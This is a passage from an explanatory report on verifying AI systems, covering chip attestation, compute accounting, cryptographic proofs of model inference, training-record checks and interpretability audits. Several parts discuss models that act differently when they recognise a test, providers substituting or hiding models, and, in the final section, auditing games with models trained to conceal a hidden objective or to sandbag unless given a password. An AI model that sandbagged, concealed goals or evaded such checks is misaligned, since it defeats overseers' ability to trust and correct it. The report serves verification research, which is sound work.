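The inspector also needs evidence that a chip used the logging firmware, which attestation can provide. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and issues a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature. When the chip starts up, a protected circuit takes a fingerprint of the software it is loading. The inspector can then send the chip a random number, and the chip signs and returns both the number and the fingerprint. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer. The inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.

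A secure enclave is a protected zone where approved software can run and the machine's owner cannot read or change what is inside. Chipmakers call this confidential computing. OpenMined's trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute relied on it.

Attestation could help with the Volkswagen problem. If the developer of the coding assistant published the fingerprint of its released model, an auditor could confirm that this model, and not a more cautious one, had answered the test questions. A customer could later check that the same model was answering their own requests. Attestation would not help if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test. It also proves only which code ran on the chip that signed. A program that trains a dangerous model can produce a valid attestation, and the signature does not show what other chips are running.

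All of this depends on the manufacturer, which could certify false keys or approve firmware with a back door. That may be acceptable when an American agency checks an American company. It is a much bigger obstacle if China has to trust a chip designed in California.

### Where the chips are

Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, has begun to use attestation for the narrower purpose of showing American export officials that chips have not moved to places where they are banned. Its Fleet Intelligence software became generally available in May 2026, and on 30 November the company announced that "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to run it, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

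An open-source program on the customer's servers collects readings such as power use, temperature, configuration and network delay. The chip signs them with its built-in certificate, and the program sends them to Nvidia, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026). The delay gives a rough location. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a signed answer comes back in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. An owner can slow the answer down but cannot make it faster than light allows. Unless someone has extracted its key, a chip in Beijing therefore can't appear to be in Singapore, because the round trip between the two cities takes at least 40 milliseconds.

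The software was optional when Nvidia first released it, and Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to stop smuggling for that reason. Making it compulsory is an improvement, but it covers a little over 100,000 chips so far, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply. Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery, which may do more than the software to stop a determined smuggler.

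A chip's location does not reveal who is using it, because a company can rent computing power in another country without importing anything. Nvidia says it will follow new American rules on remote access that took effect on 19 November. The readings that Nvidia collects for other reasons may be more useful than location for checking AI developers. Jacobs lists utilisation among them, the figure in the estimate above that developers can most easily distort. At present those readings go to Nvidia and the chips' operator, not to an auditor.

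Congress has considered requiring location checks by law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes the bill as mandating location verification, but ZDNet Korea says it would accept existing security practices and would not require companies to build tracking or remote shut-off into chips. The bill had not become law by mid-November.

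### Checks between rival states

A treaty limiting AI training would have to work even if a government helped its companies cheat. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the inspecting side two tasks. It has to confirm that declared uses of AI chips were what the other side claimed, and that there were no undeclared uses in known or secret data centres. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and propose six "layers" of checking, each of which could in principle do both tasks on its own.

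One layer relies on the chips' own security features. Two use separate devices. Network taps would copy the data chips exchange so the inspecting side could check it against the declared work, and sensors would measure things such as power use. The remaining three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are an ambitious version of the tap. Their designers published detailed proposals in 2025 for placing a guarded processor beside the AI chips. The processor would check the chips' work against agreed rules and could enforce them. "Flexible" means the parties could change the rules later through software. RAND, the research organisation where Baker works, had studied simpler controls in 2024, including requiring a chip to have a licence to keep working and limiting which other chips it could exchange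 data with at high speed.

Most of this does not exist yet, and it is easy to lose track of which parts do.

| Mechanism | Status at the end of 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secure start-up, secure enclaves, attestation | In shipped chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations | Outsiders have to trust the manufacturer |
| Location estimates | In use; compulsory for some Nvidia customers | No evidence about who uses the chip, or for what |
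| Weight snapshots by firmware | Design only | Firmware has to find the weights and recognise AI training |
| Network taps, including FlexHEGs | Design only, though some versions could fit existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chip |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-runs of sampled work | Meters exist, but methods for interpreting them are unfinished | A wasteful program could hide spare capacity |
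| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Usable now | Depends on how loyal the people involved are |

Sensor-based accounting would have to be very precise. If a data centre has 100,000 chips of the kind in the example and inspectors can account for only 90% of their work over 30 days, the missing 10% is about 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A 30% margin of error, which is tolerable in a form sent to the European Commission, would be too large here.

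Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent, and the confidence they provide together depends heavily on that independence. If each of the three layers that rely on people misses half of all violations, and the misses are independent, only one violation in eight escapes all three. But a government that can keep its engineers from talking to a foreign hotline can probably also coach them for interviews. If the same secrecy defeats all three layers, half of all violations escape. Combining people with hardware is more promising, because intimidating engineers doesn't change a power meter's readings.

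### Chips outside the register

Inspectors cannot check chips they do not know about. Shavit notes that by 2023 companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them.

Smuggling adds to this stock. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites the office of Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, as saying that reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, the $800 million from eight such networks would buy 20,000 chips. At the speed and utilisation assumed above, those chips could do 10²⁵ FLOP in about 15 days and 10²⁶ in under five months. They may not all be in one place, and connecting them is hard, but smuggling on this scale could support more than small experiments.

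Rounds's Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines their information leads to. A $50 million fine would bring an informant $5 million to $15 million, enough to make up for a lost career. Rewards this large seem more likely to bring people forward than the legal protections in most AI laws, though they can only help where the informant is within reach of American officials.

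### Thresholds that age

A threshold in FLOP also covers less over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years, far below the EU's threshold. Finding the smaller run would take roughly eight times as many inspections.

Shavit answers that the most concerning runs may be those at the frontier, which will stay large. This is reasonable for abilities that nobody has seen before, but less convincing for a known danger, such as help with biological weapons, where society cares about everyone who reaches a fixed level of ability, not just whoever gets there first. Lawmakers could lower the thresholds every year, but the thresholds would then cover more and more harmless models.

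Computation produces ability when a model is run as well as when it is trained. Someone can copy a trained model's weights and run them on ordinary consumer hardware. Shavit's scheme deliberately does not cover such hardware because, he argues, policing people's own computers would be unacceptable.

### Tampering, secrecy and cost

Shavit reports a general view among hardware security researchers that a chip's owner, who has unlimited physical access to it, can eventually defeat its protections. He relies on the fact that most physical attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide from a later examiner, especially if the packaging shows signs of opening. So inspectors have to examine the physical chips, and software alone is enough only against owners who are not trying very hard.

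Attacks earlier in the supply chain would be harder to notice, because every chip would carry the same hidden flaw. Publishing the design of the security circuits would help, and several large chip designers have agreed to use a shared open design. Someone would still have to confirm that the finished chip matches the published design, and Baker and colleagues list this check as an unsolved problem.

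Companies worry because trusted chips would concentrate valuable secrets in one place, although in theory fingerprints and trusted chips protect training data and weights reasonably well. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia over whether location features could serve as back doors, which Nvidia denies, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Governments' fear of back doors is understandable, since a mechanism that can enforce a rule can also switch off a rival's data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

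Developers would pay for the pauses during snapshots, for storing checkpoints of several terabytes each, and for the re-runs. Shavit expects these costs to grow in line with the computation a company uses, and thinks an overhead of 1% would be far easier to get accepted than one of 20%. On a $500 million training run, those overheads would be $5 million and $100 million, and nobody knows where in that range a working system would fall.

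### OpenAI's perplexity figures

Computing power is an imperfect measure of a model's ability, so some researchers would prefer to measure the model directly. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He scores the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a measure that leading developers normally keep secret, and proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on it.

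Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text it has not seen. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, and lower is better. If a model gave the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, its log-perplexity, with natural logarithms, is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 3, or about 0.92. Its perplexity is e^0.92, or about 2.5, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

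OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the newest models score below 0.8. Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further surprises between 0.68 and 0.7. He attributes most of the recent improvement to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to AI's own contributions.

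Perplexity measures only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, not the later training that teaches it to reason. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's base models hardly improved on this measure in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the products built on them became far more capable. A limit on perplexity alone would not have restricted any of that progress.

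Comparing companies is also difficult because each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If one tokenizer cuts a file into 250 tokens and another into 200, log-perplexities of 0.8 on the first and 1.0 on the second represent equally good prediction of the whole file. Dividing by the file's length in bytes instead of tokens removes this distortion. The problem may also affect comparisons within OpenAI's own series, since the company changed its tokenizer after GPT-4.

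### Can an outsider check them?

Outsiders currently have to trust OpenAI's figures because they have neither the internal code nor the base models needed to rerun the test. Microsoft came closest to rerunning it when, with OpenAI's permission, it scored its own MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code and reported 0.819. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the figures are directly comparable. This shows that a developer can share a secret test with a competitor, but Microsoft tested its own model, not OpenAI's.

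An evaluator inside OpenAI could rerun the test with very little computing power. Scoring a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about what one chip in the earlier example does in an hour. OpenAI could also run the test in a secure enclave that signs the score together with fingerprints of the model and the test file, so nobody outside the company would need to see the model or the file.

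This would establish that a particular model got a particular score, but not that the test was fair. If 5% of the test code had leaked into the training data and the model had memorised it perfectly, a true score of 0.80 would fall to 0.76, the difference between an ordinary result and the one Pachocki associates with breakthroughs in mathematics. Copies and near-copies of code are common, and if AI models wrote some of the sample, it might be unusually easy for later models to predict. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI's growth, has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may come from how the company measured it. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. To settle the question, an evaluator would need to search the training data for the test code, which requires far more access than rerunning the test.

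Companies that publish their scores voluntarily have some reason to make their models look good, but if the scores became the basis for a limit, a company close to that limit would want its models to look worse. It could leave some code out of pretraining and train the model on it later, in the phase that perplexity does not measure. It could also report an older model and hide a better one. Inspectors could detect the hidden model by counting computation, because it would have used chips not accounted for by any declared run.

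## Cryptographic and statistical proofs about models

An evaluator inside OpenAI could rerun the company's perplexity test, but most people who care about the result don't have that access. Developers guard their weights because anyone with a copy has the product. Researchers are therefore developing ways for a company to prove a statement about a model, such as what it scored or which answers it produced, without sharing the weights.

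### Committing to a model

All of these methods must first establish which model the statement is about. The developer runs the weight file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, usually of 256 bits, and publishes the fingerprint. Cryptographers call this a commitment. Changing a single weight produces an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share one, so the developer can't swap the model later and claim it is the same.

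The fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the weights, but someone who already has a candidate file can use it to confirm a guess, for example that a supposedly new model is a copy of a public one. A developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the file before hashing it.

The developer of the coding assistant and its auditor could use a commitment like this:

1. The developer publishes the fingerprint of the weights it intends to release.
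2. The auditor, working in a secure room at the company, computes the fingerprint of the file on the test machine. If the two match, the auditor runs its cyberattack tests on that file.
3. The auditor includes the fingerprint in its published opinion.
4. After the release, the auditor returns unannounced, picks some of the servers that answer customers, and computes the fingerprint of the weights on each.

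If a company has quietly moved 10% of its servers to another model, an auditor who checks 20 at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one that was moved.

The auditor has to test the same file the company serves to customers. Companies often serve a compressed copy of a model, with each weight rounded to fewer digits, and this copy has a different fingerprint. An opinion on the uncompressed model would not cover the version customers use. The filters and hidden instructions around the model need their own fingerprints too.

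Researchers at a recent meeting on AI verification paid a lot of attention to proving which version of a model is running. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, this looks feasible with current methods. It is commercially useful because developers themselves want to know if an insider or an attacker has tampered with a deployed model.

### Checking an answer against the weights

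A customer sees only text and can't inspect the provider's servers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without the customer noticing. The provider could send some requests to a smaller model, round the weights more coarsely, ignore part of a long conversation or cut the hidden reasoning short.

The simplest check, which Brundage and colleagues recommend to auditors, is to compare statistical patterns in answers. This requires nothing from the provider, but Song, an independent researcher, cites work showing that it fails if the provider substitutes 20% or fewer of the answers.

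A provider that cooperates can supply better evidence. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025), the provider saves a 258-byte summary of the model's activations for every 32 tokens generated. A checker with the same weights runs the prompt and reply through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating the reply token by token, and compares the activations with the summary. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

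The comparison has to tolerate small differences because AI calculations are not exactly repeatable. Computers round their results, so the order of the steps matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer does the addition first and 1 if it does the subtraction first. Chips that divide the work differently therefore get slightly different activations from the same model and input.

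The summaries for a 1,024-token reply take up about 8 kilobytes, so the method puts very little burden on the provider. Its main weakness is that the checker needs the weights and the full text, including any hidden instructions. It suits an auditor with white-box access or a government facility, but customers of a company that keeps its weights secret can't use it.

### How a proof can hide the weights

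A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they carried out a computation as stated, without revealing the secret inputs. The most relevant kind here, the zkSNARK, is short enough to send with a model's answer, and anyone can check it later without contacting the provider.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less computation than doing it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Say a provider claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 5,000 rows and columns. Redoing the product in the ordinary way takes about 125 billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random list r of 5,000 zeros and ones and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes about 75 million. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half of the time. After 20 random lists, the chance of missing the error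 is less than one in a million.

Modern proof systems use more powerful relatives of this check, in which the checker doesn't need to see the matrices. The provider commits to all the intermediate numbers in its calculation, then hashes those commitments to get the random points at which it must answer questions about the numbers, so it can't pick convenient points. Zero-knowledge versions also mix in random numbers so that the answers reveal nothing about the weights.

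### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a system of this kind that its Frontier Red Team built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes uses ranging from consumer products to checking whether companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

Anthropic tested FlashProve, its provable inference prototype, on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active per token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the provider first spends about 39 minutes generating a commitment to the weights. This commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, and the customer downloads its 6.5 MB once. For each request, the provider generates a proof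 at about 110 tokens per second on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and a customer can check it in 17 seconds on an ordinary 24-thread processor.

The earlier system VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), whereas FlashProve takes about nine seconds. But generating a proof still takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as an ordinary server needs to process the same text.

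A provider wouldn't have to prove every answer, however. It could store the records needed for the proofs, let an outsider choose 0.1% of the answers at random afterwards, and prove only those. At 72 times the normal cost, this would add about 7% to its computing bill. If the provider had sent 10% of requests to a cheaper model, it would have to prove about 30 of every 30,000 answers, and there is about a 96% chance that at least one of those 30 came from the wrong model. A large provider that routinely substituted models could therefore be caught fairly cheaply, as long as an honest provider could always produce a proof when asked.

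FlashProve currently handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain. It works only on models like Maverick, which use a fraction of the network for each token. By default, a proof covers a single token of the reply. An optional setting checks every token by a looser standard, and Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this setting made no measurable difference to speed.

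The system also has security gaps. Its proofs hide the model's weights but not its architecture, and Anthropic warns, according to Infobae, that the time taken to generate a proof could leak information about the weights. The team proved its protocol sound using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The fast program that people would actually use to check the system's proofs has no such guarantee, although it agreed with a slower reference program in every test. According to Help Net Security, the team does not guarantee that its paper, Lean protocol and running code all describe the same system.

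Anthropic has an interest in the result, but it has released the code for others to examine. According to Mint's *What is FlashProve?*, Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its own products.

### The model in the proof and the model in use

The biggest obstacle to using FlashProve is that its proofs apply to an integer version of a model, not the ordinary one. Proof systems need exact whole-number arithmetic, so the team converted Maverick to integers, and the converted model sometimes outputs different words than the original.

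In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports that on ordinary text, FlashProve's integer model ranked a different next token first than the 16-bit original did at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At the lower rate, if these differences were independent, the chance of agreement on all 100 tokens of a short reply would be 0.932¹⁰⁰, or less than 0.1%. Ticong reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's first choice at every position. A provider that serves the ordinary model therefore can't prove most of its replies under the strict standard, even if it is honest.

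One solution is to serve the integer model to customers. Solberg's system, Sable, does this and proves the whole reply, including where it stopped and any random choice among likely words. By his account, FlashProve doesn't check random choices and would accept a reply that the provider had cut short. Solberg works for MoonMath.ai, whose system competes with FlashProve, but Infobae also reports that FlashProve covers only replies written without randomness.

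Serving the integer model reduces quality somewhat. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, has 8.3% higher perplexity than the original. Two newer models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, which customers might accept. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would be enough to reveal a secret model's weights, so he recommends the system for open models.

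Another solution is to leave the ordinary model alone and check it within a tolerance. Song's FlashProve-Next commits to a record of the computation and proves a random sample of it. If half of the work is bad, each check has an even chance of finding a bad piece, so 20 checks would all miss it about once in a million times. But a provider that derives the random sample from its own hash can retry in private until it gets a favourable one. Allowing for 2⁶⁴ retries raises the number of checks needed to 315. If an outsider supplies the random choice after the provider has committed, Song needs only 153, though he also accepts a higher chance of error in that case.

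At these settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much work to produce the proof. The prototype takes about 570 seconds to prove a reply that a small model wrote in 5.5 seconds. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also check samples, but they accept a weaker guarantee to cut proving time for Llama-2-7B from minutes to milliseconds.

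The published systems differ in what they prove as well as in speed, so the times in this table are only roughly comparable.

| System | Largest model | Time to generate the proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one inference | Yes |
| SLP (2026) | Llama 2, 70 billion | 1,259 seconds for 5 of the model's 163 blocks | No |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
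| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, about 17 billion active | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, when run in batches | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next (2026) | Qwen3, 4 billion, at reduced test settings | 160 seconds of chip time | By design, but the security proof is unfinished |

### Proving a test result

A developer that can prove its model's answers to a set of test questions can also prove the model's score. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) combines proofs of a model's answers across a whole data set into a claim about the model's accuracy or fairness. Anyone can check the claim without seeing the weights, and can later check that the same committed model is answering their own requests.

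The computing and data that proofs require matter much less for a test than for a public service. The cyberattack test of the coding assistant had 3,000 requests. If each used 1,024 tokens, FlashProve would take about 7.8 hours on one chip to prove them all. The auditor would have to download about 56 GB of proofs and spend around 14 hours checking them. An auditor could easily manage this, so testing is a more realistic first use than customer service.

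The developer has to commit to a model before seeing the evaluation questions, because otherwise it could train the model on them. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) therefore has the developer commit to a saved copy of its model before the auditor chooses the evaluation. The auditor would still need new questions each time, because the developer sees the questions when it runs the model.

"Attestable Audits" (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that also keeps the questions secret. The developer sends its encrypted model, and the auditor sends its encrypted questions, to a secure enclave on a computer that may belong to a third party. Both sides can read the testing program beforehand. The enclave attests that it is running that program and releases a signed score tied to fingerprints of the model and the test. The team tried the method with a version of Llama 3.1.

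Enclaves require far less computation than zero-knowledge proofs. Song cites measurements on an H100 in which confidential computing reduced the amount of text processed by 2.9% when the chip handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one. Companies already have other reasons to build enclaves. Anthropic, for example, has described similar tools for protecting its model weights from theft and its users' data from exposure. But the testing program must not leak the questions through its output. Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, so zero-knowledge proofs would make more sense between rival countries.

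### Proving how a model was trained

Claims about training are harder to prove because a training run takes much more computation than any test. If a proof cost 72 times as much as the computation, as with FlashProve, proving a $500 million run would cost $36 billion. Most methods for large models therefore have someone re-run small parts of the training.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced this idea in *Proof-of-Learning*, mainly to help a developer show that it had trained a model and not stolen it. As in Shavit's later scheme for inspecting chips, the verifier re-runs parts of the training, but it concentrates on the steps that changed the weights most. It accepts the record if the resulting weights are close to the copies the developer saved during training.

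A forger can exploit the tolerance that proof-of-learning allows when a verifier re-runs training. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that someone who has only the final weights can invent a series of saved copies leading to them, then make tiny changes to the training data until each re-run lands within the tolerance. This took less computation than real training. Fang and colleagues (2023) reached a similarly negative conclusion in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. The original method is now mainly of historical interest.

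*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds two measures that make forgery harder. The developer must commit in advance to the random numbers that set up the training, so it cannot search for convenient ones. The verifier also checks whether the model has memorised the data it was supposedly just trained on, because a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has recently trained on.

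For example, a developer might claim that it trained a model on a collection of medical papers between two saved copies. If the model's log-perplexity fell by 0.05 on those papers and by 0.01 on similar papers outside its training data, the claim is plausible. If it fell by 0.01 on both, the developer probably used something else. The team found that its checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time.

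The checks are better at exposing a largely false training record than one with a small addition left out. If a developer slipped harmful data into one of 1,000 stretches of training and the verifier re-ran 50 at random, the chance of re-running that stretch would be 5%. A short stretch can be enough to teach a model a hidden behaviour, so this is a serious gap for safety, but it matters less for estimating how much computation the run took.

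The verifier also needs the data and the saved copies, which developers are unlikely to hand over. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, by Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), uses zero-knowledge proofs so that developers can keep both private. The developer commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An outsider can then ask, for example, whether a copyrighted image is in the data, and get an answer with a proof that the developer computed it from the committed data. The team did this for image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are much smaller than today's language models.

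### Audits in which both sides keep secrets

Enclaves are one kind of privacy-preserving machine learning, a group of methods for computing on data that the people running the computation can't read. Another is secure multiparty computation, which requires less trust in a chip and relies instead on mathematics and on the participants not sharing what they hold.

To hide the number 7, an auditor could split it into two shares, 4,312 and −4,305, and give one to each of two servers. Neither server can work out the 7 from its own share. To multiply the secret by 3, each server multiplies its own share, giving 12,936 and −12,915, which add up to 21. If the multiplier is a model weight that must also stay secret, the servers have to exchange messages to do the multiplication. A language model needs billions of multiplications for every token, so the method is slow.

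In an audit, this would let a developer test its model on questions the developer never sees. Questions too dangerous to circulate, such as detailed ones about biological weapons, would stay secret, and the developer couldn't train on them afterwards. It would also reduce the Volkswagen problem, since a company that can't read a request can't easily send it to a more cautious model. However, the model still processes the question and could recognise it as a test.

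Hiding requests can also help verify the answers. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes two protocols built on this idea. One, run with secure multiparty computation, was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method for a single pass through Llama-2-7B. Its guarantees are weaker, and the comparison, from February, predates FlashProve.

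### A valid proof of the wrong thing

A flawless proof would confirm a test score, but an expert would still have to judge whether the questions were hard enough and whether the model behaved during the test as it would with a real criminal. The same is true of an audit of dated logs. Examining the model's internals might help with the second judgment, if researchers can find a reliable way to do it.

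The developer also chooses which weights to commit to. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider fills much of a supposedly large model with zeros or other trivial weights. The proofs are valid because the answers come from the committed weights, but the provider does far less computation than the model's published size implies. A customer who checked only the proof would not detect this, though an auditor who had tested the committed model would probably notice its poor answers.

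Valid proofs about one model, however many, cannot show that a second exists, such as an unfiltered version that only the company's engineers use. To detect it, an outsider would need to choose which computations the company has to account for.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would use network taps like those that Baker and colleagues propose. The operator would commit to the records from the taps, and inspectors would re-run a random sample of the work. The design keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback, in case they mature into the better choice. With either method, the operator would have to explain work that the inspectors had picked, including any done by a model it had never declared.

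## Inspecting model internals as a means of verification

A cryptographic proof can tie an answer or a test score to a particular file of weights, but it can't show how those weights would respond in an untested situation. Someone who has the file can look for clues in the model's calculations. In their 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues wanted interpretability research to help auditors do this, and they expected interpretability to become a key part of audits wherever AI could harm people's rights or welfare.

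Brundage and colleagues set two conditions for a useful method of inspecting a model's internals. It should give users enough insight to understand how the model makes its predictions, and its explanations should be faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model really does. Faithfulness is hard to test because there is usually no known correct explanation to compare against. If people could already predict a model's behaviour in all circumstances, they wouldn't need the method. Brundage and colleagues also warned that a clear but misleading explanation could lead people to trust a system that did not deserve it.

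### Who does the looking

A company can inspect its own model and publish the results, but this is still self-reporting, however technical the evidence. It can also let an outsider run the company's inspection tools, or give the outsider access to the weights so they can use their own tools.

| Arrangement | What the outsider has to take on trust | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer inspects its model and reports the result | Nearly everything, including what the developer left out | The report can be accurate but one-sided |
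| An outsider inspects the model with the developer's tools | That the tools work and cover the relevant dangers | The outsider shares the tools' blind spots |
| An outsider inspects the weights with its own tools | Little, once a fingerprint confirms that customers use the same weights | The outsider's tools may be too weak |

A developer's inspection tools can have blind spots even if the developer acted in good faith. If the developer of the coding assistant built its tools from text that hardly mentions hacking, an outsider who uses them to search for hacking-related activity may miss it.

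The case against relying on a company's own explanations comes from a debate about European law. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own system, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining to a customer why its software refused a loan. The customer may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so the bank has a reason to choose one that is hard to contest.

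Common explanation methods leave plenty of room to choose among accurate explanations. For example, a bank's program might approve a loan for anyone who earns at least €30,000 or lives in certain postcodes, and refuse an applicant who earns €20,000 and lives elsewhere. The bank can truthfully tell him that he would have got the loan if he had earned €10,000 more. It is also true that he would have got it if he had lived in one of those postcodes, but that answer might support a discrimination complaint. An examiner who checks the bank's explanation against the program will find it correct. Bordt and colleagues conclude that examiners would usually do better to test the decisions directly.

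Their technical argument concerns explanations of single decisions based on tables of personal data, and language models are very different. But a developer reporting on its model's internals has even more to choose from, including the method, the part of the network and the examples. It could try several combinations and publish the most reassuring result.

### What an inspector measures

The simplest inspection tool is a linear probe. Researchers run a model on many honest and dishonest statements, record the activations, and look for a weighted sum that is higher for the dishonest ones. If each activation had only two numbers, honest statements might give (1, 4) and (2, 5) and dishonest ones (4, 1) and (5, 2). Subtracting the second number from the first gives −3 for the honest statements and 3 for the dishonest ones. A new statement with activations of (5, 3) would score 2, so the probe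 would flag it as dishonest. Real activations contain thousands of numbers. A probe may also pick up something that merely accompanied dishonesty in the examples, such as awkward phrasing.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks an activation down into a few "features" from a large catalogue. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. In steering, they add a chosen pattern of numbers to a model's activations while it writes and observe how its answers change. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary words.

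To find out whether tools for inspecting model internals work, researchers need a model with a known flaw. In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw and other teams, who don't know what it is, look for it.

### Two games between people

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training scored answers, and to conceal this when asked. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). This was encouraging, but three successes in four tries are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. Teams can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so tests with human teams will always produce small samples.

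*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, about detecting models that conceal their abilities during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two underperformed unless their input contained a hidden password. The other three were benign, but the red team could give them odd habits that might look suspicious. A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception, then another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models.

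| Model | What the red team did | Blue team's confidence that it was sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Made it copy a weaker model's answers unless a password came first | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Made it fail hacking exercises if its tool descriptions had the usual indentation | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign; sometimes switches language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
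| Baobab | Benign; overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign; a small model padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the blue team classified only Oak correctly, partly by luck, because its strongest suspicion concerned a reasoning test on which Oak was not sandbagging. It also said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". With training, it classified two of the five models correctly, Cedar and Maple, but got Oak wrong. Random guessing would have averaged 2.5 correct.

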